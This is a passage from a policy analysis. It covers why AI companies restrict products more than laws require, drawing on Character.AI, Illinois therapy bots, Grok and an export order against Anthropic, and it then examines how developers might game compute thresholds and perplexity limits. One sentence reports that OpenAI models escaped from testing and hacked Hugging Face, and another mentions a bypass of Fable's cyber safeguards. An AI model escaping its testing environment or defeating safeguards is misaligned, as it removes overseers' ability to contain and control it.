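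Restrictions seldom have a single cause. Chappidi and Singh count fear of liability as a legal reason for abandoning an AI system, but not resistance from users and campaigners. The difference matters for policy because narrowing a badly drafted rule will not bring back a feature that a company dropped to avoid bad publicity.

### Character.AI and minors

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and it became popular with teenagers. In October 2024 the family of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had killed himself after becoming attached to its chatbots, sued the company. On the same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, the company introduced changes to stop sexual conversations with minors. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* lists other safeguards the company tried, including a tool for parents, a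 filtered set of characters and notices about time spent.

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Until then, minors could chat for up to two hours a day.

No law required this. Two weeks earlier, California's governor had signed SB 243, which from January 2026 required companion chatbots to disclose that they were machines and to have a procedure for suicidal users. For users known to be minors, they also had to suggest a break every three hours and take steps against sexual content, so California evidently expected minors to keep using them. The governor vetoed a stricter bill the same day, partly because it might have led companies to ban minors altogether. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots*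 (Moen, 2026), a compilation by an app maker, lists twelve companion-chatbot laws in eleven states by October 2026 and describes them as requiring disclosure and crisis referrals.

The lawsuits are the most likely main reason for Character.AI's ban on children talking to its chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) cites them along with growing pressure from lawmakers. The day before the announcement, two senators introduced a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, denied that specific safety concerns prompted the decision and called it the right thing to do.

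The company had spent a year trying narrower safeguards. They did not end the lawsuits, and Anand said the company had already lost much of its under-18 user base because of them. It therefore had less to lose from a ban in 2025 than it would have had a year earlier. The ban still affected many people. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 2.1 million US accounts had a declared age under 18. That is about a tenth of the 21.6 million US accounts cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), but the under-18 count includes dormant accounts and leaves out children who gave a false age.

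Character.AI said it would check ages with software, and with facial recognition and identity documents if that failed. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the checks, although child safety advocates praised the age limit.

In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue the company. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint objects that the company removed only open-ended chat and left minors with other features that the state considers harmful, including a new one called Stories. SB 243 required less than a ban, but Kentucky considered the ban insufficient. A company that considers both the statute and the lawsuit has little reason to look for the narrowest restriction that would satisfy the statute.

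Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, according to the filings, legal costs contributed but the business was unsustainable even without them. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that rules on minors ruin chatbot companies.

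### Therapy chatbots in Illinois

In August 2025 Illinois enacted the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation. Self-help material is exempt if it does not "purport to offer therapy".

Ash, an app sold as the first AI designed for therapy, stopped people in Illinois from creating a profile, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). An Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) adds that Ash urged those users to email their legislators about "misguided legislation". Another app, Earkick, stayed available in Illinois but changed its description of its cartoon panda from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Earkick's chief executive told the AP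 that much about the Illinois law was still "very muddy".

Ash clearly left Illinois because of the law, since the app had launched as exactly what the state was banning. The message to legislators suggests that the company also hoped to change the law, but the possible penalties alone would have justified leaving. A user writing for Cities 92.9, an Illinois radio station, said about 1,500 residents had used Ash. If the state counted each resident as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $15 million, far more than the app could hope to earn from so few users.

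A narrower safeguard would not have satisfied the Illinois act, which bars even licensed therapists from using an AI that communicates therapeutically with clients. The ban covers systems like Therabot, which a Dartmouth College team tested in a randomised trial with a person monitoring every conversation. After eight weeks, its users had meaningfully milder symptoms than people who had not used it. Nicholas Jacobson, the research lead, told the AP that Illinois offered no clear way to prove that an app was safe and effective. Utah instead required mental health chatbots to protect users' data and disclose that they were not human, which companies can do without leaving the state.

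Supporters of Illinois' ban on AI therapy had good reasons for it. The Consumer Federation of America complained that therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio had invented licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* describes a therapy chatbot that named a tall bridge in reply to a message suggesting a risk of suicide.

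But the act applies to companies that offer therapy, and people can ask a general chatbot for the same help. OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to the law firm Steptoe. Nobody appears to have measured where Ash's 1,500 users went. The ban may have moved most of them from a product built for mental health to general chatbots that were not, to licensed therapists, or to no help at all. Seven states had banned therapy chatbots by November 2026 (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*), so researchers can now compare several dates and populations.

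Ash also left the United Kingdom in January 2026 over concerns that it was breaking regulations there (Aguilar 2026, *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*). That makes it less likely that the company left Illinois purely for political effect.

### Grok's image tools and the features withdrawn in summer 2026

In late December 2025 users of X discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs on request and post the result publicly. On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures to show real people in bikinis and similar clothing, even for paying subscribers, and that it would block the generation of such images in countries where they were illegal.

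The subscription rule was a badly aimed blanket restriction. It stopped free users from making harmless edits, such as brightening a holiday photograph, but let subscribers keep undressing strangers in photographs for another five days. The January 14 rule was much narrower, and X introduced it so quickly that it could probably have started with it. Even after that rule, reporters still obtained sexualised material from the separate Grok app.

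Public anger and pressure from regulators came at the same time, so the dates do not show how much each contributed. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend after the subscription rule, and Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. The AI Act did not yet ban such tools, but the scandal was one reason lawmakers added a ban in July 2026.

Some companies dropped image features altogether that summer. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, reports that an AI feature in Google Earth lasted a day and an Instagram photo tool lasted a week. She attributes the withdrawals to both a public backlash and the EU's labelling duties, which began on 2 August.

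The backlash is the better explanation. The EU had fixed the August date two years earlier, so a company that feared the duties would have been unlikely to launch a feature days before they took effect. The duties also require labels but do not ban the feature, and systems already on the market had until December to meet the marking duty. If the labelling rule did play a part, labelling the features was the obvious narrower safeguard. Google and Meta may have decided that features their users disliked were not worth the work of labelling.

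### The export-control order against Anthropic

In June 2026 Anthropic cut off every user of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because it could not identify the users that a government order covered. On 9 June it had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June it received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's central sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

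The order therefore left Americans in the United States free to use both models. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees and most foreigners living in the country, though not permanent residents. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown.

Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it "must" do so to ensure compliance, presenting its own judgment as if it were part of the order. Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), explains more precisely that the order took effect at once and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

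Anthropic could have blocked foreign IP addresses and asked American users to declare their citizenship, but every false declaration would then have risked a penalty. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and the company could not have checked passports that evening for a product with hundreds of millions of users. A narrower restriction looks easier for Mythos, which had few partners, although those partners employ foreigners too. The government eventually approved organisations instead of individuals. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June it dropped the licence requirement for Mythos at a list of named entities. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

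The order differs from the other cases because its text was clear and already very broad. Neither a lawsuit nor public anger played a part. Anthropic restricted more than the order required only because it could not check nationality, so American users lost access too. The company had no obvious wish to lose them, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and objected to the order from the first day.

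The order may also have exceeded the government's powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model's weights or code, so calling this a "release" of technology stretches the term considerably. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the order unprecedented. A customer sued on 23 June, but the controls ended before the case could make much progress.

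Anthropic's users got Fable back with a stricter filter. The government had acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic says that the new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company had already deliberately set its filters to catch requests that it knew were probably harmless, like the cut-off of 25 in the invented example. To soften the effect, it passes blocked requests to an older model. It promises to reduce the errors, but does not publish how many harmless requests it blocks.

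A developer has more reason to make such a filter too strict than too lenient. Commerce reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if Anthropic fails to meet its commitments, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). A programmer whose ordinary request is refused can only complain or change suppliers. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater obstacle than European regulation to Europeans' access to the best models.

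### What the evidence from content law shows

Nobody has yet measured over-restriction across AI products, but researchers have studied it for two decades in the law on online content. In 2004 Sjoera Nas of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom posted a text from 1871, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers. She then complained to each under a false name, posing as the copyright holder, and seven took it down. The experiment was small, but the text was certainly lawful, so each removal was an over-restriction.

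The American law FOSTA, which took effect in April 2018, made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases. It also weakened websites' immunity from claims over sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its entire American personals section within days of the Senate vote, before the president had signed the bill, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. The closure affected people looking for a date as well as people selling sex.

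The US Government Accountability Office reported in June 2021 that prosecutors had brought one case under the law's new criminal provision. One person had sought damages under the law, and a court had dismissed that claim. So Craigslist was cautious because the possible penalty was large, and later enforcement did little to justify that caution.

The harm from FOSTA is harder to measure. In *Erased* (2020), Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers who worked online. Of these, 72% reported greater economic instability after the law, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents were volunteers, and the FBI had seized Backpage, the main site for advertising sex work, under older laws five days before FOSTA was signed, so the survey cannot separate the effects of the two events.

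Critics expected Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) to have the same effect on a much larger scale, with platforms deleting whatever anyone complained about. From January 2018, the law required large social networks to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. William Echikson and Olivia Knodt of CEPS collected the platforms' reports for the first six months.

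| | Items complained about | Removed or blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 11% |
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21% |

The platforms rejected most complaints, so the worst prediction was wrong. But the figures do not show how many of the removed posts were lawful, and Germany later fined Facebook €2 million for under-reporting complaints.

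A better design compares Germany with a country that had no such law. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Raphaela Andres and Olga Slivko, 2021) compares Twitter users who followed the German far-right party AfD with followers of its Austrian counterpart, the FPÖ, before and after the law. Hateful language fell in the German users' tweets about migration, while their tweets on other topics did not change. If Twitter had been deleting indiscriminately, other topics would probably have been affected too. The study covers only some users of one platform, and it does not test whether each lost tweet was unlawful.

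A 2024 study by the Future of Free Speech, an American think tank, shows that platforms remove a great deal of lawful speech, but it provides little evidence of how much of this Germany's NetzDG caused. Its legal reviewers judged that 99.7% of the deleted comments they examined on German Facebook pages, and 98.9% on German YouTube channels, had been lawful. The comparable shares in France and Sweden were also high, at 87.5% or more, and Sweden had no law like NetzDG. Platforms also delete insults and spam under their own rules, and page owners delete comments they dislike.

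The two laws probably had different effects because NetzDG fined companies for running a bad complaints system, so a single wrong decision carried little risk, while FOSTA threatened prison and could endanger a whole service. If so, AI laws that punish each individual failure will produce the broadest restrictions, which matters for how lawmakers might use safe harbours. Two laws are limited evidence for a general rule, however, and Craigslist also had an easier choice because it was giving up only a minor section, while Facebook would have had to give up its main business.

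### When a broad restriction is right

A broad restriction can be the best choice while verification is poor. In the invented example, the €500 that the company expects to pay for each minor may be far less than the harm done to that child. If the true harm averages more than about €1,160, refusing everyone who looks under 25 is better overall, even counting the adults' losses. A much higher figure is easy to defend for a product linked to suicides. Wrongly refusing an adult is also easier to undo than a child's death, since an adult who loses a chatbot for a year can have it back.

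This is a good argument for what Character.AI did, especially because the company had tried narrower safeguards first. It is weaker for X's subscription rule, which left the dangerous use open to anyone who paid. For Fable, the government and the company disagreed about the size of the harm. Anthropic says that even its small Haiku 4.5 model could reproduce the one working exploit in the Amazon report. If that is true, the shutdown had almost no benefit.

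The argument depends on verification staying poor, and a ban reduces the company's incentive to improve it. A company that has banned teenagers also gains nothing from learning to serve them safely. Better verification has drawbacks too. Adults would have to provide a face scan or an identity document to use a chatbot, and some would rather not use it. In the example, if half of the 9,000 adults refused to show identification, a perfect age check would exclude 4,500 adults, more than the crude cut-off of 25 does.

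## Staying below a compute threshold

Character.AI and Anthropic cut off more people than a rule required because they could not tell which users it covered. It is easier to tell which models are covered, because the AI Act and the three state laws use compute thresholds. A developer that trains a model with slightly less compute than the threshold avoids the duties, or at least the presumption that triggers them.

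### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers chose training compute partly because a developer can estimate it before release. Epoch AI, in an article written with policy writers at Google DeepMind, adds that auditors can check it after training and that figures from different companies are comparable.

How well compute tracks a language model's capability depends on how developers train it. Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples (fine-tuning) and with reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and a scoring system rewards good answers. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of the compute, and a bigger pre-training run reliably gave a more capable model.

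California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions in SB 53, considering how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test based on a count of operations is fairly simple and developers can apply it early, but outsiders can seldom verify the count because developers usually keep their figures secret from competitors.

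In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes him asking whether regulation should depend on the number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 computations.

### What each law counts

Developers spend compute on many things besides the main training run, and the laws treat these differently.

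The AI Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to all methods meant to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that another model writes). Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, providers should estimate their total before a large pre-training run starts, and the estimate may be off by up to 30%. The guidelines also treat any later changes a provider makes to its own model as part of the same model, so spreading fine-tuning over several releases does not restart the count.

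California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". It does not mention synthetic data. The bill New York legislators passed in June 2025 had a separate clause for models made by distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The final RAISE Act uses California's definition instead.

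Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, then 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, 1 × 10^25 for other fine-tuning and 2 × 10^25 for generating synthetic data with a different model.

| What the count includes | Total FLOP | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as SB 53 and RAISE name them | 9 × 10^25 | No |
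| All of these and synthetic data, as in the AI Act | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

The model is far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 however its compute is counted. Its status in California and New York depends on whether generating practice material is a "material modification" of a model, which no court has decided. If the developer had spent all 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total under the state laws would have been 1.1 × 10^26, and it would clearly have been a frontier model.

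None of these counts clearly includes the compute used to train a teacher model. Epoch AI notes that the compute used to train separate reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, goes uncounted. It adds that the Chinese developer Moonshot used models to generate whole practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and that it is unclear how much of this is "synthetic data".

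Given the 30% tolerance, a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may actually have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold.

### Notches and bunching

Because a compute threshold is a notch, a developer whose plans put it a little above the line has a reason to cut back.

Suppose, with invented figures, that cutting a planned training run by *s* per cent costs the developer 0.02 × *s*² million dollars, since small cuts hardly hurt and deep ones do. If the duties above the line cost $2 million, the cut pays as long as

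0.02 × *s*² < 2,

which holds for cuts of up to 10%. Every developer that planned a run between 10^25 and about 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP would then stop at 10^25. An observer who plotted all training runs by size would see a pile of them at the line and a gap above it. If the duties cost twice as much, the largest worthwhile cut would rise only to about 14%.

Economists have measured this pattern in France, where many labour-law duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. In the years studied, these included setting up a works council, sharing profits with staff and drawing up a formal plan before large redundancies. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that the number of firms falls abruptly at 50 employees. It compared actual firm sizes with those a model predicts without the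 threshold, and estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. It put the total loss at 3.4% of French GDP, or 1.3% if wages had been free to fall.

Some French firms that reported fewer than 50 employees may have had 50 or more. In a 2010 paper in the French statistics institute's journal, Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier found that the drop in the number of firms at 50 employees was much weaker in social-security records than in tax returns, where firms report their own headcount. An AI developer can likewise get below a compute threshold by using less compute or by under-reporting what it used, but under-reporting doesn't make the model less capable.

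The French method would not work for AI today because it needs accurate sizes for many firms. The French records covered hundreds of thousands of firms. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and had to estimate the compute of many of them. The errors in those estimates are probably much larger than the 11% gap in the invented example.

French firms can also stay at 49 employees for decades, while a leading AI developer would have to hold its models back for as long as the rule lasts to stay below a compute threshold. Epoch AI estimated that pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs grow by 11% in less than a month, which is enough to undo a 10% cut, so a frontier developer that made such a cut would delay the duties only briefly. Notches therefore matter more to a developer that expects to stay near the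 threshold, such as a smaller company whose models are a few years behind the largest.

The laws also soften their notches somewhat. The AI Act's threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest. Under the state laws, a large developer that already has one frontier model must publish a safety framework anyway, so keeping its next model below the line saves it that model's transparency report and little else. (Its revenue matters too, and companies can respond to that with their corporate structure.)

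### What a count can miss

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can make a model more capable without a matching rise in its official compute count. The paper covers the AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the paper's estimates still matter for the state laws.

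| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | 14.4% more compute gives a detectable improvement | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Reuse of an earlier model | Up to about 10 times less compute | Cover any model whose teacher is above the line, or lower the line tenfold |
| Expansion of a smaller model | 20–76% less compute | Lower the line to 5 × 10^25 in the US and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or further |
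| More compute per answer | 100–1,000 times more per answer can replace about 100 times in training | Convert the excess into training compute and add it |

The 15% for fine-tuning comes from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Errors vary by about 1% from one run to another, so Pistillo and Villalobos looked for an improvement of 2%, which takes

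0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the compute. They did not want regulators to count everything, because ordinary fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original compute, and the Hugging Face site alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama.

Later evidence weakens the case for ignoring small amounts of extra compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built its reasoning model o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute, none of which would have counted under a 15% rule. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 also computes for longer before it answers. The state laws avoid this problem by including all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but they weight every operation equally, even though an operation spent on reinforcement learning seems to have contributed far more than one spent on pre-training.

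The tenfold compute saving from reusing a model is a rough average of very different results. In one experiment, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, while another distilled model needed 50 times less. Many of the examples are small language models from before 2024. Distillation also has a commercial purpose, since small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta used distillation to train its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth.

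The legal difficulty arises when a company trains a teacher model above the threshold but sells only a student model below it. Pistillo and Villalobos would apply the rules to the student. The state laws partly address the problem by treating any company that trains such a teacher as a frontier developer, whether or not it releases the model. But the student does not count as a frontier model, so releasing it requires no transparency report.

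Expansion means adding new, untrained parts to a trained model, so that the larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch. The AI Act's cumulative count probably includes the compute for both stages, but it does not adjust for the fact that expansion takes less compute overall.

The last technique is to spend more compute on each answer without changing the model. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses a thousand times the usual compute per answer could perform like one trained with 10^26, so Pistillo and Villalobos would treat it as above the EU's threshold. They doubt that many companies would do this to avoid regulation, since they would pay extra for every request. A company with millions of users could hardly afford it, but one that sells a few valuable answers might. Regulators would also have to monitor hundreds of smaller models.

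A developer and a regulator could disagree about the factor in every one of these corrections. For example, an estimated saving of 20–76% from expansion implies an American threshold between 2.4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure such savings. California asked its reviewers to prefer early, simple and verifiable definitions, and a count with disputed correction factors would meet none of these criteria.

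### Whether developers have gamed the line

Nobody appears to have shown that a developer cut a training run, or rearranged its compute, to stay below a legal threshold. The most important new evidence came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. These included some that advanced the frontier, and many had used considerably less. McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

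Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would therefore not be frontier models under the state laws, although they were among the most capable on sale. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the same post, noted that because the claim covers only "most" models, the company's largest, Fable and Mythos, could still have exceeded the compute threshold.

McCandlish therefore argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone misses capable models, and that it had kept an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's models had escaped from testing and hacked the site. McCandlish also said that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures, so OpenAI would need to confirm his claim about its models.

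Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. In October he complained that a bill written by Anthropic and circulating in Congress "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and warned that costs for smaller developers would help the best-funded laboratories.

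Anthropic's disclosure, four days after those remarks, undercuts the hundredfold comparison, since some models that advanced the frontier were less than ten times above the proposed line. Sacks's concern about smaller companies is harder to dismiss. Compute gets cheaper, so a fixed line of 10^25 will in time cover companies that nobody would call frontier developers. Anthropic's suggestion that the line apply to large developers would address much of this concern if the bill has such a limit. Complying with the lower line would be cheap for a company that already publishes safety frameworks, but not for a competitor without them. That commercial interest does not make the proposal wrong, and a company trying to stay below 10^26 would have little reason to request a lower line.

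### Efficiency and avoidance look alike

Two developers could each release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP that performs as well as a rival's model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. One might have found better algorithms, while the other planned a larger run, cut it when the law passed, and made up the difference with methods that the law does not count. Outsiders could not tell these cases apart from the models or any published compute figures, and both companies could truthfully describe their training as efficient.

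If the first developer is typical, the threshold is out of date, and lawmakers could help for a while by lowering it. If the second is typical, developers will respond to a lower threshold in the same way.

Even so, how much compute a company's training runs use is some evidence of its motive. A company avoiding the threshold has no reason to reduce compute more than it must, so its runs should cluster just below 10^26. Anthropic described many runs as using considerably less than that, which fits efficiency better than avoidance. This evidence is not conclusive, because small models are also cheaper to serve, and a company may prefer them for that reason alone.

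Better evidence would come from data that companies hold:

- The compute of every large run, including those for models never released, from before and after the law took effect.
- A breakdown of compute by use: pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data, and the training of teachers and reward models. A sudden shift towards uncounted uses after a law passes would suggest avoidance.
- The planned size of each run and the reason it stopped. A run that ended at 9.9 × 10^25 with chips idle and the model still improving would need explaining.

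Companies could doctor the last of these records, as the tax advisers in McBarnet's account did when they recorded a business purpose in meeting minutes. A breakdown of compute is harder to fake if outside auditors can check it against chip usage and electricity bills.

Some of this information may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, how much AI research AI systems do themselves, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also plans to place outside evaluators inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. It wants to show the public how fast AI is advancing. The reports could also help a regulator spot bunching, if they covered individual runs and more than one company published them.

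### How many models cross each line

Forecasts of the number of regulated models depend on the same uncertain figures. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 (90% confidence intervals). It also forecasts that each year will add more models than the year before. If lawmakers instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the number would stay at around 14 to 16 a year.

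At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and none known to be above 10^26. According to Epoch AI, the first model estimated to have exceeded 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, the figure that Crowell & Moring cited.

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that estimates of how many models exceed 10^26 are too high. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. This method overestimates compute if the model did well because of better algorithms. Nesov had put some Claude Opus models at about 3 × 10^26 and now thinks some were below 10^26. So fewer models may have crossed the states' threshold than the forecasts imply, but the number of highly capable models has not fallen. A legislator who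 read the forecasts as a count of dangerous models would underestimate how many there are.

The forecasts could also be too low, because Kumar and Manning did not count modified versions of existing models, some of which will be subject to legal requirements of their own.

### The dispute over limiting loss

In late 2026 AI companies began to argue about a different measure, pre-training loss, which would not have the problem with efficient training. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and of an unreleased model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that came next, its loss on that word is −ln *p*, and developers average this over a large sample. Researchers often convert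 the average into "perplexity", *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

Pachocki proposed that developers voluntarily agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. A legislature could adopt similar limits. Perplexity measures the result of training, so a developer that reached a limit with a tenth of the usual compute would still have to stop there.

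Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but identified three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes the drawbacks in detail.

Loss does not reflect anything done to a model after pre-training. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on the overall capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

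Companies could also game the measurement. Kaplan argued that some changes to training worsen the measured loss without weakening the model, so a company could meet the limit while giving up almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share this worry in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They note that a trivial oddity in a model's output can make its perplexity infinite while the model remains very capable. Auditors would notice something that crude, but subtler cases may be ambiguous because companies have honest reasons to change how their models process text. Larsen and colleagues want technically skilled auditors to read the training code and data, and to train a suspect model a little further to see what it can do.

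Kaplan's last objection was that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning. He considers this riskier because a model that learns from flawed rewards can pick up unwanted behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents.

A weaker form of this objection applies to compute thresholds. The state laws count reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by shifting compute to it. But if an operation spent on reinforcement learning adds more capability than one spent on pre-training, a developer close to 10^26 operations would gain the most by using its remaining compute for reinforcement learning. A law meant to reduce catastrophic risk could then encourage the training method that Kaplan considers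 more likely to go wrong. Developers have strong commercial reasons to use reinforcement learning anyway, so the law's effect would be hard to detect.

Pachocki had himself named several weaknesses of the limit: it neglects later training, figures are hard to compare across companies, it is not linked to tests of specific dangers, and it is uncertain how low loss can go. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make the figures comparable with a shared test dataset. They add that under any cap on capability, companies would go on finding better methods without using them, and a thief, or a company that broke its promise, could then catch up very quickly. They still support the limit because they expect it to provide more time and think developers can amend a standard once one exists. Kaplan would track loss together with what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring,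 and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds see them as a filter rather than a measure of danger. Transformer's autumn 2024 article describes a two-stage system in which regulators use compute to choose which models developers must test for dangerous capabilities, then restrict a model only if the tests find any. Without a filter, every developer would have to run expensive tests on every model, which would hurt start-ups most. According to the article, the alternatives are worse because the number of users and a model's demonstrated impact are weaker indicators of capability and often become known only after release.

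This is a strong argument for having some threshold, but not for any particular number. Transformer assumed that new dangers would appear first in models trained with unprecedented amounts of compute. Anthropic's disclosure shows that models can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold set there misses some of the most capable ones. Epoch AI still expects frontier capabilities to keep arising at the top of compute spending. Transformer had allowed for changes to the threshold, such as counting reinforcement learning or covering smaller models with similar abilities. An early draft of SB 1047 took the latter approach and would have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024.

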